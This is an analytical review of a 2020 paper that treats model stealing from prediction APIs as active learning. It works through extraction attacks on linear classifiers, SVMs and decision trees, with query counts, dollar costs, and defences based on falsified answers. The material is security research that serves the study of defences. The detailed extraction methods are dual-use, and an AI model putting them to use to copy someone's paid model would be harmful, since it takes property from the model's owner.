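# Model Extraction as Active Learning: The 2020 Paper by Chandrasekaran and Colleagues

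## How stealing a model became a learning problem

Model extraction, or model stealing, means using a machine-learning model's answers to queries to copy or closely approximate it. The attacker sends inputs, collects the predictions and trains a new model on the pairs, without access to the original model's parameters or training data. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, which Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2020, showed that learning theorists had long been working on the same task. In active learning, the learner chooses the inputs whose labels it will see, and researchers had been designing algorithms for this since the 1980s. An attacker can use such an algorithm unchanged if the algorithm can generate its own inputs.

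Model extraction targets prediction services. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller firms such as BigML let a customer upload a data set, train a model on it and query the model over the web for a fee. When Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the market in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries and BigML between $0.10 and $5. Both also let a model's owner charge others to use it.

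The most obvious reason to copy a model is to get its predictions for free. A customer can also exploit a training service by uploading a huge data set, letting the provider bear the cost of training, and extracting the model before paying many prediction fees. The number of queries needed depends on the size of the model, so training on more data doesn't protect the provider. Copies also help with evasion, since a spammer who has a copy of a filter can test messages against it privately.

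An attacker can also use a copy of a model to recover its training data. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable face from a face-recognition model, but it needed about 20,600 remote queries per person, or some 800,000 for all 40 people in the data. Tramèr and colleagues first extracted the model with 41,216 queries, then ran the reconstruction on their copy and recovered all 40 faces.

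### Solving for the parameters

Their main attack relied on a convenience that every large service offered. Along with the predicted label, the server returned a confidence value, the probability that the model assigns to that label. For logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, the probability of a "yes" on an input x with d features is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where w holds one weight per feature and β is an offset. Rearranged, this reads ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. The left side is a number the attacker can compute from the answer, and the right side is linear in the d + 1 unknowns. So d + 1 queries give d + 1 linear equations, and solving them yields the model (provided the queries do not all lie on one flat surface, which random queries almost never do).

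A made-up lending model has two features, income and debt, each on a standard scale, and its secret parameters are w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5. The attacker submits three applicants.

| Query (income, debt) | Confidence in "repays" | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, so the attacker now has the whole model. The attacker could send all three queries in a single batch because none of them depended on an earlier answer.

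Tramèr and colleagues tested this method on logistic regressions they had trained on public data. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The method also works on neural networks with one hidden layer, but the equations are then nonlinear, so the attacker has to solve them by numerical optimisation, which isn't guaranteed to find the exact model. For a network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

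An obvious countermeasure is to stop returning confidence values. The lending model would then answer the three queries with "yes", "yes" and "no", and infinitely many boundaries fit those answers. Tramèr and colleagues anticipated this defense. They noted that learning theorists had studied the problem of learning from such answers for years, and they adapted two older algorithms to it. The resulting attacks still matched the target on more than 99% of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving.

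In their 2020 paper, Chandrasekaran and colleagues objected that nobody had yet defined model extraction formally. They regarded the label-only attacks of 2016 as a preliminary exploration that had passed over newer and faster algorithms. Their setting is oracle access, in which the attacker can submit inputs and sees only the predicted label, though their own survey found that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all still returned confidence scores for classifiers. Extraction is harder with labels alone, and an attack that succeeds under this restriction also succeeds against a server that returns more.

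### Learners that choose their examples

In ordinary, or passive, learning, the algorithm receives a fixed set of labelled examples drawn at random from some source. Researchers developed active learning because labelling examples is often more expensive than collecting them. A hospital may hold a million scans but only have the money for a radiologist to read a thousand, so the choice of scans affects how well the algorithm learns.

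Active learners differ in where their inputs come from. A pool-based learner selects inputs to be labelled from a large, static collection of unlabelled ones. A stream-based learner receives inputs one at a time and must decide immediately whether to request a label for each. In query synthesis, also called learning with membership queries, the learner can create any input, including inputs that would never occur in real data. Human annotators have trouble labelling these, because a synthetic image may not show anything recognizable, but a prediction server labels any input in the right format.

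A threshold on a line shows how many fewer queries a learner needs when it can choose its inputs. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the secret rule labels everything below some point w* as −1 and everything above it as +1. The learner's task is to find w*.

With query synthesis, the learner runs a binary search. It first queries 0.5. If the answer is +1, the threshold lies to the left, so it queries 0.25 next. Each answer halves the interval that can still contain w*, so after 10 queries the interval is 1/1024 wide, or about 0.001.

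A passive learner has to wait for random examples to land close to the threshold. If inputs are spread evenly along the line, the chance that at least one of 1,000 examples lands within 0.001 to the right of w* is about 63%, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 examples. In general, the passive learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε for an error of ε, while binary search needs log₂(1/ε).

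Pool-based and stream-based learners achieve most of the same saving in labels. Given 1,000 unlabelled points, a pool-based learner can sort them and run the binary search over the sorted list, again using about 10 labels. A stream-based learner that requests labels only for points inside the interval still in doubt would use around 14 on average over 1,000 points. Both need those points to begin with, whereas query synthesis needs no data, which matters a great deal to someone stealing a model.

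With more features, the threshold becomes a halfspace, a linear classifier that labels an input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a halfspace by its unit normal vector w, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to the boundary. The label of x is the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. This boundary runs through the origin, but giving every input an extra coordinate fixed at 1 allows for an offset like β. A passive learner needs on the order of d/ε examples to learn a halfspace in d dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, while an active learner needs about d·log(1/ε) under certain assumptions about the data.

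Without its confidence values, the lending model is a halfspace, since it answers "yes" exactly when w·x + β is positive. Doubling all three of its parameters would change the confidence values but none of the labels, so an attacker who sees only labels can recover the boundary but not how steeply the probabilities change around it.

A query-synthesis learner makes up its own inputs, so there is no natural data distribution on which to measure its mistakes. For halfspaces, the paper instead uses geometric error, the distance ‖w* − w‖ between the unit normal vectors of the original and the copy. This distance ranges from 0 for a perfect copy to 2 for one that points the opposite way, and when it is small it nearly equals the angle between the two boundaries in radians. An error of 0.01 is a little over half a degree, and if real inputs were spread evenly in all directions, the copy would disagree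 with the original on about 0.3% of them. But real inputs may cluster near the boundary, where a slight tilt changes many labels, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues concede that geometric error sometimes has no direct relation to accuracy on real data.

### The extraction experiment

The paper defines theft precisely through a game between an adversary and a server, an approach borrowed from cryptography. The game has a public class of models F, such as all halfspaces in d dimensions, along with a measure of error, a tolerated error ε and a budget of q queries. The server holds a secret model f* from F. The adversary receives a description of F and sends up to q inputs, one at a time. For each input x, the server returns f*(x), and the adversary uses the answer to choose its next input. The adversary then outputs a candidate model. The game returns 1 if the candidate's error is at most ε,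 and 0 otherwise.

An adversary carries out an *ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ* against F if, for every f* in F, the experiment returns 1 with probability at least γ over the adversary's random choices.

This definition is demanding because an attack must work for every f*. An attack that copies most lending models but fails on a few awkward ones does not qualify at any useful confidence, even if it would save a real thief money. The definition leaves the error measure open, so it covers both a thief who wants the exact parameters and one who only wants a model that behaves much the same. For linear regression, where the server's answer is a number, equation solving is a 0-extraction attack of complexity d + 1 and confidence 1.

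The paper's central result, Observation 1, is that a query-synthesis learner for F with query complexity q(ε, δ) can be used to carry out an ε-extraction attack of complexity q(ε, δ) and confidence 1 − δ. Whatever the labelling function in F, such a learner makes at most q(ε, δ) queries and, with probability at least 1 − δ, ends with a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. The thief runs the learner and, whenever it requests the label of some x, submits x to the prediction service and feeds the answer back. The service returns f*(x), as the learner's usual oracle would, so the learner's guarantee still holds. The thief then submits the final hypothesis, whose error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, so the experiment returns 1 with at least that probability.

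Pool-based and stream-based learners do not slot into this argument so neatly. They begin by drawing inputs from the real distribution, and their guarantees refer to it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose query synthesis because they wanted to assume nothing about what the attacker knows, and a thief may well have no idea what the customers' data look like. (Thieves who do hold real data have further options.)

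By Observation 1, existing results in learning theory immediately yield extraction attacks. In 1993, for example, Kushilevitz and Mansour gave a query-synthesis algorithm for Boolean decision trees whose query count is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of nodes and 1/ε. An attacker can use it to steal such trees with the same number of queries, and without the details about the path through the tree that the 2016 attack on trees exploited.

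The paper's other example, on halfspaces, is less well supported. It cites a 2015 algorithm by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that needs roughly 2d·log(1/ε) queries, and concludes that this gives extraction with confidence 1. The evidence it cites for that figure is experimental. Experiments can make the attack credible, but they cannot establish a confidence of 1, because the definition requires success on every halfspace.

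### Whether the two problems are equivalent

Later in the paper, Chandrasekaran and colleagues call extraction under oracle access "equivalent to QS active learning", where QS stands for query synthesis. Observation 1 does not establish this, because it shows only that a learner can be turned into an attacker. Equivalence also requires the converse, that an attacker can be turned into a learner, and the paper does not argue for it.

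The missing half is easy to supply, because the two definitions describe the same game in different words.

| Active learning by query synthesis | Model extraction |
|---|---|
| Learner | Adversary |
| Oracle | Prediction server |
| Hypothesis class, known in advance | Public model class F |
| Labelling function | Secret model f* |
| Query complexity q(ε, δ) | Query budget q |
| Success probability 1 − δ | Confidence γ |

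An adversary in the extraction experiment chooses any inputs, sees only their labels, and outputs a model from F that is close to f* with high probability, for every f* in F. This makes it a query-synthesis learner, except for the small difference that an extraction attack has a fixed ε and a fixed confidence, whereas a learner must work for any ε and δ. The converse therefore needs a family of attacks, one for each pair of values. It also needs the model class to be known, as the experiment assumes. Tramèr and colleagues had allowed for attackers who do not know whether they face a decision tree or a logistic regression, and the equivalence as stated does not apply to them.

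The result follows quickly from its definitions and is not deep, but it is valuable because it lets security researchers use work on active learning. The paper proves that active-learning algorithms can be used to extract models, which helps attackers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues remark that the active-learning literature could also be used to study when extraction is impossible. That would help defenders, but it depends on the converse, that every attacker is a learner, which the paper does not prove. If the converse holds, any lower bound on the number of queries a learner needs also applies to attackers.

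The threshold on a line gives a small example. Eight yes-or-no answers can come out in only 256 ways, so a thief who follows a fixed strategy has at most 256 possible final guesses. Each guess is good for thresholds up to 0.001 away on either side, so together they cover only about half of the line. No such thief can therefore guarantee an error of 0.001 with eight queries, but a bound this small doesn't protect anyone selling predictions from a one-feature model.

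### From the 2018 version to the published one

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) presented most of the same argument in the first version of the paper, *Model Extraction and Active Learning*, which appeared in November of that year. Its conclusion calls the main result "Theorem 1". The published paper calls it an observation, which is fair given how short the proof is. The published paper also adds attacks on non-linear classifiers, whereas the 2018 experiments covered only halfspaces.

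Some numbers also changed between the 2018 text and the published version. Both use Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack on linear classifiers as a baseline. The 2018 text reports geometric errors of 77.2 and 3.02 for this attack on two of the data sets, while the published version reports 0.071 and 0.162. The 2018 figures are impossible for unit vectors, which are never more than 2 apart, but vectors of the wrong length would explain them.

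The 2018 abstract announces "the first definition of extraction defense", but none of the paper's three numbered definitions defines a defence. The closest it comes is a symbol for the probability that a server that deliberately falsifies some answers will mislabel a particular input. This describes what a defence does to the answers but not how much protection would be enough, yet the paper later calls one such defence "not secure".

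The published abstract mentions only "discussing possible defense strategies", although the paper's conclusion still describes the work as the first to formalise security for prediction services. Neither version contains a real definition, which would have to require both that no adversary with q queries gets within ε of the model except with small probability, and that honest customers still receive answers accurate enough to be worth paying for.

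## The attacks and what they cost

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested three attacks, on halfspaces, kernel support vector machines and decision trees, all built from public data sets. The servers answered every query truthfully. The researchers counted queries and, for halfspaces, converted the counts into dollars at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per online prediction. The halfspace attack has by far the best evidence. The other two work less well than one would expect from the paper's headline figures.

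### Shrinking the set of candidates

The halfspace attack uses an algorithm from *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis* by Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015). The attacker must know the number of features, d, and starts with one input of each label. The server's normal vector w* has length 1, so the attacker is looking for a point on a sphere.

Every answer rules out part of that sphere. If the server labels x as +1, then ⟨w*, x⟩ is not negative, so w* lies in the half of the sphere that faces x. The candidates that fit all the answers so far make up the *version space*, a patch of the sphere that shrinks as answers come in. Ideally, the attacker would choose queries that each cut the patch in half. With two features this is easy, because the patch is an arc of a circle and the attack is a binary search. With 64 features, computing the patch and halving it takes too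 long to be practical.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore replace the patch with an ellipsoid. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the largest ellipsoid that fits all the answers so far and has its centre μ on the sphere. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves quickly.
2. Among the inputs perpendicular to μ, pick the one that points along the ellipsoid's longest direction.
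3. Submit that input, record the label and start again.

Any input perpendicular to μ splits the ellipsoid into equal halves, because each candidate on one side has a mirror image on the other. But random perpendicular cuts can leave a long, thin ellipsoid that has almost no volume but still contains candidates that are far apart. Cutting across the longest direction prevents this. With 25 features and a target error of 10⁻⁴, the algorithm needed less than 3% as many queries as a learner that chose randomly among perpendicular inputs.

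Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote the attack in about 50 lines of MATLAB and ran it on four data sets with 13 to 64 features. The attack never took more than two minutes. On the largest data set, which contained handwritten digits, it reached a geometric error of 10⁻⁴ after 900 queries, at a cost of $0.09. Equation solving, which uses the confidence values, would have needed 65 queries, so hiding those values adds about eight cents to the attacker's cost.

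Their program stopped when the copy came within the chosen distance of w*, but a real thief cannot measure that distance. They also tried stopping when the estimate had changed little over the last several rounds, and the errors and query counts were similar.

Geometric error can be a poor guide to accuracy on real data, but this matters less when the error is only 10⁻⁴. The copy would then disagree with the original on about 0.003% of evenly spread inputs, so it would disagree often on real data only if much of that data lay very close to the boundary.

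### How close 900 queries is to the minimum

The counting argument from the one-feature threshold also works here. After q answers there are at most 2^q possible final guesses, and the targets within ε of any one guess fill a small cap that covers roughly ε^(d−1) of the sphere. The caps must cover the whole sphere, so

q ≥ (d − 1) · log₂(1/ε), approximately.

Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009), in *Analysis of Perceptron-Based Active Learning*, mention this argument in passing to show that no learner can beat a rate of d·log(1/ε). Neither they nor Chandrasekaran and colleagues calculate the minimum number of queries for a particular attack. For the digits, it is 63 × 13.29, or about 837. If the attack only has to succeed half the time, the minimum falls by just one query.

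| Data set | Features | Geometric error | Queries used | Approximate minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 64 | 0.01 | 470 | 419 |
| Digits | 64 | 0.001 | 700 | 628 |
| Digits | 64 | 0.0001 | 900 | 837 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.0001 | 400 | 385 |

The first two query counts are rounded because they come from price labels on a plot in the paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues. The attack uses between 4% and 12% more queries than the minimum. On the digits dataset at the smallest error, using only the minimum would save the attacker less than a cent.

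Nobody has proved that the algorithm always does this well. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured a rate of about 2d·ln(1/ε), which would mean roughly 1,180 queries for the digits rather than 900. The difference may be because their experiments used a faster version of the first step that allows only ellipsoids aligned with the coordinate axes.

The data sets are also small. A model with 10,000 features would need at least 133,000 queries for the same error. These would still cost only $13, but the computation becomes slow because the attacker solves a new optimisation problem after every answer. With 200 features and 5,000 answers, solving it once took 35 seconds even in the faster version. The attacker can reduce the computation by choosing several mutually perpendicular queries per round.

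### The older line search

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared their attacks with one from Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), which studied spammers who want to get a message past a filter while changing it as little as possible. Such a spammer does not need a complete copy of the filter, so Lowd and Meek distinguished the problem from active learning. But for filters with continuous features, their method does estimate every weight in the process.

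The attack begins with one accepted and one rejected input and changes the first into the second, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The feature that caused the flip must have a non-zero weight, and the attacker sets the size of that weight to 1. The attacker then uses a binary search along that feature to find a point on the boundary, steps one unit away from the boundary, and measures how far each remaining feature must move to bring the input back across it.

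The lending model has weights of 2 for income and −1 for debt, and an offset of 0.5. At zero debt, its boundary is at an income of −0.25. If income drops by 1, to −1.25, debt has to fall by 2 before the answer changes from "no" to "yes". The weight of debt is therefore −1/2 times the weight of income, which matches the model's actual weights.

| Data set | Queries | Geometric error | Queries relative to the newer algorithm |
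|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 189 | 0.071 | 1.67× |
| Breast cancer | 940 | 0.162 | 3.19× |
| Digits | 1,879 | 0.665 | 2.62× |

The newer algorithm in the last column is a second query-synthesis learner, not the version-space attack. It was designed for servers that falsify answers, but here it ran on truthful answers with an error target of 0.01. For breast cancer, the paper reports 970 queries in its text but 940 in its table.

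An error of 0.665 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees. The line search's copy of the digits model would disagree with the original on more than a fifth of evenly spread inputs, which makes it a poor copy. But Lowd and Meek proved that their method can estimate each weight to within any chosen factor 1 + ε, and a small ε would keep the geometric error small too. Errors this large suggest that the 2020 experiments used a loose tolerance or set some important weights to zero. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the line search was not meant to minimise geometric error.

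The line search has to find a separate boundary crossing for every feature. If a feature has a tiny weight, the crossing is far away and takes longer to find. The query count therefore grows with d·log(1/(aε)), where a is the smallest weight as a fraction of the weight vector's length. This is a disadvantage compared with the version-space attack, whose query count does not depend on a.

Both attacks need features that can take any value, but many real filters only record whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that with such yes-or-no features, even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient method is known. Evading the filter is easier than copying it, because they also gave an efficient way for a spammer to find an accepted message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

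### Curved boundaries

A kernel support vector machine gives an input x the score

ŷ(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b,

and its label is the sign of the score. The xᵢ are stored training examples with weights αᵢ, b is an offset, and the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. With the radial basis function kernel, which the attack targets, similarity fades with distance. Each stored example then pulls nearby inputs towards its own label, and the boundary can curve.

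This model is still a halfspace, but in a transformed space with infinitely many dimensions. A halfspace attack would generate points in that space, many of which would correspond to no input that anyone could submit. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead modified adaptive retraining, an attack by Tramèr and colleagues. That attack looks for points near the server's boundary by line search and uses a query for every step of the search.

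Their version, *extended adaptive training*, searches on the attacker's own machine. The attacker queries the server to label some uniformly random inputs, then trains a local model on them. In each round, the attacker generates a batch of random points, scores them all with the local model, and sends the server only the point whose score is closest to zero, where the local model is least certain. The attacker adds the answer to the training data, retrains, and continues until the query budget runs out. Generating and scoring points requires no queries, so each round uses only one.

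| Data set | Adaptive retraining: queries | Accuracy | Extended version: queries | Accuracy | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% | 11× |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% | 9× |
| Adult | 10,901 | 96.98% | 48 | 98.2% | 227× |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% | 5× |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues claim their attack uses 5 to 224 times fewer queries "with comparable test accuracy" (their figures for Adult give 227). On three of the four data sets, accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points, which is a lot when the older attack was already above 98%. On Diabetes, the error rate rose from 1.5% to 5.2%, about three and a half times as high. The number of queries a passive learner needs is proportional to 1/error, so accepting that much more error would by itself cut the queries by a similar factor. A fair test would have run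 both attacks to the same accuracy.

Adult is the exception, since the extended version used far fewer queries there and also scored higher. The accuracies in this experiment are probably rates of agreement with the target model, because the paper's decision tree for Adult is right only 81.2% of the time. If so, 48 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs. The target may have been very simple. The published figures do not rule out, for instance, that it gave nearly every test input the same label.

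The attack also assumes that the thief knows the type of model, its kernel and its settings. A thief who doesn't know the settings can train a copy for each plausible combination and keep the one that matches best, as Tramèr and colleagues did. Active learning does not speed up that search. There is also no proven limit on the number of queries the learner needs, so Observation 1 provides no such guarantee for the attack.

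### Decision trees from labels alone

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests on its features until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. The path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues requires the server to return an identifier for the leaf along with the label. The attacker varies one feature at a time and finds the limits of the current leaf by seeing when the identifier changes. The attacker then explores the neighbouring leaves the same way. Queries with missing features can shorten the attack if the server accepts them.

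Chandrasekaran and colleagues wanted an attack that needed only labels. They argue that few services offer what path-finding requires, although their survey lists Google and Microsoft as returning the leaf. They adapted *importance-weighted active learning*, an algorithm that Beygelzimer and colleagues published in 2010. The attacker goes through a stream of inputs and decides for each one whether to query the model for its label.

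For a new input x, the attacker takes the tree that best fits the answers so far and alters it so that x gets a different label. The attacker then measures how much worse the altered tree fits those answers. If the fit is hardly worse, the past answers leave the label of x in doubt, and the attacker queries it. If the fit is much worse, the label is already fairly clear, and the attacker queries x with a probability that shrinks as the difference in fit grows. An answer obtained with probability p counts 1/p times in later rounds, to make up for similar inputs that the attacker skipped.

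The cut-off for a certain query after n inputs is

√(c₀ ln n / (n − 1)) + c₀ ln n / (n − 1),

where c₀ is a constant that the attacker chooses. Beygelzimer and colleagues set it to 8 in their experiments on trees. The cut-off is then about 0.29 after 1,000 inputs and 0.03 after 100,000. The simplest way to alter the tree is to relabel the leaf that x reaches, and this cannot raise the error by more than that leaf's share of the inputs. So even after 100,000 inputs, the attacker would still pay for every input that lands in a leaf holding less than 3% of them. On a tree with many small leaves the method would skip very little, which may explain the two largest counts in the results.

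| Data set | Original's accuracy | Path-finding: queries | Importance weighting: queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81.2% | 18,323 | 244,188 | 80.2% |
| Steak | 52.1% | 5,205 | 1,334 | 73.1% |
| Iris | 86.8% | 246 | 361 | 89.4% |
| GSS happiness | 79% | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.3% |

The label-only attack needed about 13 times as many queries as path-finding on Adult and GSS happiness, and about 1.5 times as many on Iris. On Steak it needed only a quarter as many, and the copy was 21 points more accurate than the original. At Amazon's halfspace price, the largest attack would cost about $25, compared with $2 for path-finding.

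In the Steak result, the extracted tree was more accurate than the original but was not a faithful copy of it. Accuracy is how often a tree matches the true labels, while *fidelity* is how often the two trees match each other. The extracted tree was right on 73.1% of inputs and the original on 52.1%, so they must disagree on at least 21%. Fidelity is therefore at most 79%, and it could be as low as 25%. The extracted tree's only information about the true labels came from the original's answers. It may have scored higher because it was simpler, for example by giving the most common label more often than a badly overfitted original did.

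Two trees can also have similar accuracies but often give different answers. On Adult, trees with accuracies of 81.2% and 80.2% could disagree on almost 39% of inputs if they made their mistakes in different places. The published figures thus show that the attack produced trees about as useful as the originals on three data sets, but not how closely the copies resembled the originals.

Importance weighting was designed for inputs drawn from real data. The attack uses uniformly random inputs instead so that the thief needs no data, but any guarantee then applies to errors on random inputs rather than on the inputs customers send. Chandrasekaran and colleagues rely on experiments to show that this works. They describe an extension to random forests, which let many trees vote, but they test this method only on single trees.

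### Exact copies from explanations

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, later achieved perfect fidelity on trees by attacking services that reveal more, in this case by explaining their decisions with counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a nearby input that would have received a different label, such as a rejected loan application with just enough extra income to be approved. Some regulations, including the EU's AI Act, push providers towards greater transparency, and counterfactuals are one way to supply it.

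The attacker starts with the whole input space and queries its centre. Suppose there are two features between 0 and 1, and the closest counterfactual to (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature changed, so the tree must have a boundary at 0.4 on that feature. The attacker divides the space there and repeats the procedure in each part, asking for the closest counterfactual inside that part. When none exists, every input in the part has the same label and the attacker moves on. Once no parts remain, the copy gives the same label as the original on every possible input. Its internal structure may differ, so a single tree can reproduce a random forest's labels.

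In the worst case, if two features have ten thresholds each, the attack needs 241 queries, while someone who already knew the tree would need 41 to confirm it. With five such features, the numbers are 322,101 and 101. Khouna and colleagues proved that no attack that works by repeatedly dividing the space can improve on this ratio. Trees trained on real data were much easier to copy. In tests on five data sets, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding to copy a decision tree exactly. It also copied random forests trained on COMPAS, a data set on criminal reoffending, and the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest.

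*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (NeurIPS 2025) does not replace the label-only attack. One counterfactual can reveal the exact position of a boundary that would otherwise take a binary search to find, so the two attacks' query counts are not comparable. The guarantee of an exact copy also depends on the server always finding the closest counterfactual. If the server missed one that existed, the attacker would treat a region with more than one label as having only one, and the copy would no longer be exact.

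## Defending a model by changing its answers

So far the server has answered every query truthfully, but its owner could have it give false answers now and then, hoping to spoil a thief's copy without much harm to honest customers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined two forms of this defence, called output perturbation, for classifiers with two labels. Flipping every label with the same probability is nearly useless. Making false answers more likely on some inputs than on others works better, although the researchers also found an attack on it.

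### Flipping labels at random

Suppose a server flips each label it returns with probability ρ = 0.4. Customers then get a wrong answer two times in five, which is poor service. But a thief can send the same input many times and take the majority answer, which will nearly always be right.

Proposition 1 in the paper puts a price on this. Take a query-synthesis learner that needs q queries to get within ε of the model with probability 1 − δ, and a server whose answers are false with probability at most ρ, where ρ is below ½. A thief can then carry out an ε-extraction attack with confidence 1 − 2δ using

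8 / (1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

queries. The thief runs the learner as before, but submits each of its inputs r times and passes on the most common label. By a standard inequality (the Chernoff bound), the true label fails to win a given vote with probability at most e^(−r(1−2ρ)²/8). Setting r to 8/(1−2ρ)² · ln(q/δ) brings this down to δ/q, so the chance that any of the q votes goes wrong is at most δ. If none does, the learner has seen only true labels, and it fails with probability at most δ. Together that makes 2δ.

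For the handwritten digits, the undefended attack took 900 queries. With ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 8/0.04 = 200 and the logarithm is about 9.8, so the thief repeats each query about 1,960 times. The attack then takes 1.76 million queries and costs $176. The constant 8 is larger than necessary. A sharper inequality (Hoeffding's) allows 2 in its place, which reduces the cost to $44.

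Voting still wastes queries, because the thief uses enough of them to be nearly certain of each answer before moving on to the next. In 2017, Chen, Hassani and Karbasi published *dimension coupling*, an algorithm that needs fewer queries. It splits a problem with d features into d − 1 smaller ones, solves each with a search that tolerates wrong answers, and combines the results. The thief has to know ρ in advance. On the digits with ρ = 0.4, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 36,546 queries to reach an error of 10⁻⁴, which cost $3.65.

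Other attacks could not do much better than dimension coupling. An answer that is false 40% of the time carries only about 0.029 bits of information, while a truthful one can carry a full bit. The counting argument gave a minimum of about 837 truthful answers for the digits, so a reliable attack on this server needs roughly 837/0.029, or 28,800, and dimension coupling used about 27% more. Random flips therefore make any attack at least 34 times as expensive here, but that raises the minimum only from eight or nine cents to about $3. Even at ρ = 0.49, when the answers are barely better than coin flips, the minimum is only about $290.

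The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that the server randomizes its answer independently each time a query is repeated. If the server stored its answers instead, it would give the same label every time, and voting would not help the thief. But this is a weak defence, because the thief can change the input very slightly between repeats. Two nearly identical inputs almost always have the same true label, and the server will have no stored answer for the new one. Storing answers also does nothing against attacks that never repeat a point.

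### A new classifier for every query

In 2014, a year before they published the version-space attack, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed a subtler defence. Their server learns a Gaussian distribution of classifiers with mean μ instead of a single classifier. The distribution is narrow enough that almost any classifier drawn from it predicts well. For each query x, the server draws a new classifier w and returns the sign of ⟨w, x⟩.

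Far from the boundary, nearly all of these classifiers agree. Close to it they split almost evenly. If the distribution has standard deviation σ in every direction and the input has length 1, an input at distance m from the average boundary gets a false label with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, the probabilities are:

| Distance from the boundary | Chance of a false label |
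|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 49.6% |

This pattern hinders efficient attacks, because binary search and similar methods save queries by closing in on the boundary, where the answers are least reliable. Proposition 1 no longer applies, because no single ρ below ½ bounds the noise for every input. A thief could still repeat each query and take the majority answer, but at a distance of 0.0001 from the boundary, by the formula, the thief would need more than 100 million repeats per query.

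The 2014 evaluation compared this defence with a fixed classifier and with a fixed classifier plus independent noise. On 15 public data sets, the thief's geometric error was typically about ten times as large against the randomized server, with no notable loss of predictive accuracy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues then tested the defence against query synthesis. They classified each point that dimension coupling generates with 1,000 classifiers drawn from the distribution, and on average the label differed from the true one about half the time. Most of the points that the version-space attack generated also lay very close to the boundary, and they concluded that neither method would recover the model.

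### Averaging over random points

They broke the defence by giving up on clever queries. Their Algorithm 1 is a passive learner:

1. Draw m points uniformly at random from the unit sphere and ask for their labels.
2. Multiply each point by its label, +1 or −1, and average the results to get a vector v.
3. If v is long enough, return its direction as the copy. Otherwise report failure.

A point labelled +1 is probably on the same side of the boundary as μ, and a point labelled −1 is probably on the opposite side, so multiplying each point by its label usually gives a vector on the same side as μ. When these vectors are averaged, their components perpendicular to μ cancel out because they are equally likely to be positive or negative. False labels make the average shorter but don't change its direction. They are also not that common, because random points are rarely close to the boundary. With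 64 features, a typical point is around 0.1 away from it.

The thief has to guess an upper bound σ̂ on the noise, and can tell from the length of v whether the guess was far too low. The paper advises lowering σ̂ after a failure, but its proof implies that the thief should raise it. The proof also assumes equal noise in every direction. The 2014 defence can learn a lopsided distribution, and then the perpendicular contributions may not cancel exactly and the copy may be slightly tilted.

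The guarantee requires

m = (15π)² / ε² · d · max(1, dσ̂²) · ln(2d/δ)

queries. For the digits, with σ̂ at its smallest allowed value of 1/√d and δ = 0.05, an error of 0.1 takes about 110 million queries, or $11,000. An error of 0.001 takes 1.1 trillion, or $112 million. No one would pay that for a digit classifier.

The experiments were far cheaper because Chandrasekaran and colleagues divided the constant (15π)², about 2,200, by factors such as 100 or 1,000. Reaching an error of 0.1 then took at most 10⁴ queries, or $1, and an error of 0.001 took about 10⁷, or $1,000. The proof does not cover these runs, and the $1,000 figure is probably somewhat low. Even with truthful answers, random variation in the average means the method needs about π(d − 1)/2ε² queries. For the breast-cancer data, which has 30 features, that is 46 million queries, so a few thousand dollars seems more likely.

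### Is there a free lunch?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues take this as a sign that there is "no free lunch" for defenders, and that a provider may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction. They suggest this but don't prove it. Their evidence is one attack on one defence of one kind of model, and the attack is expensive if the thief wants a precise copy. Without a defence, copying the digits model to within 0.001 cost seven cents. The 2014 defence raised that price more than ten-thousandfold, apparently with little effect on customers.

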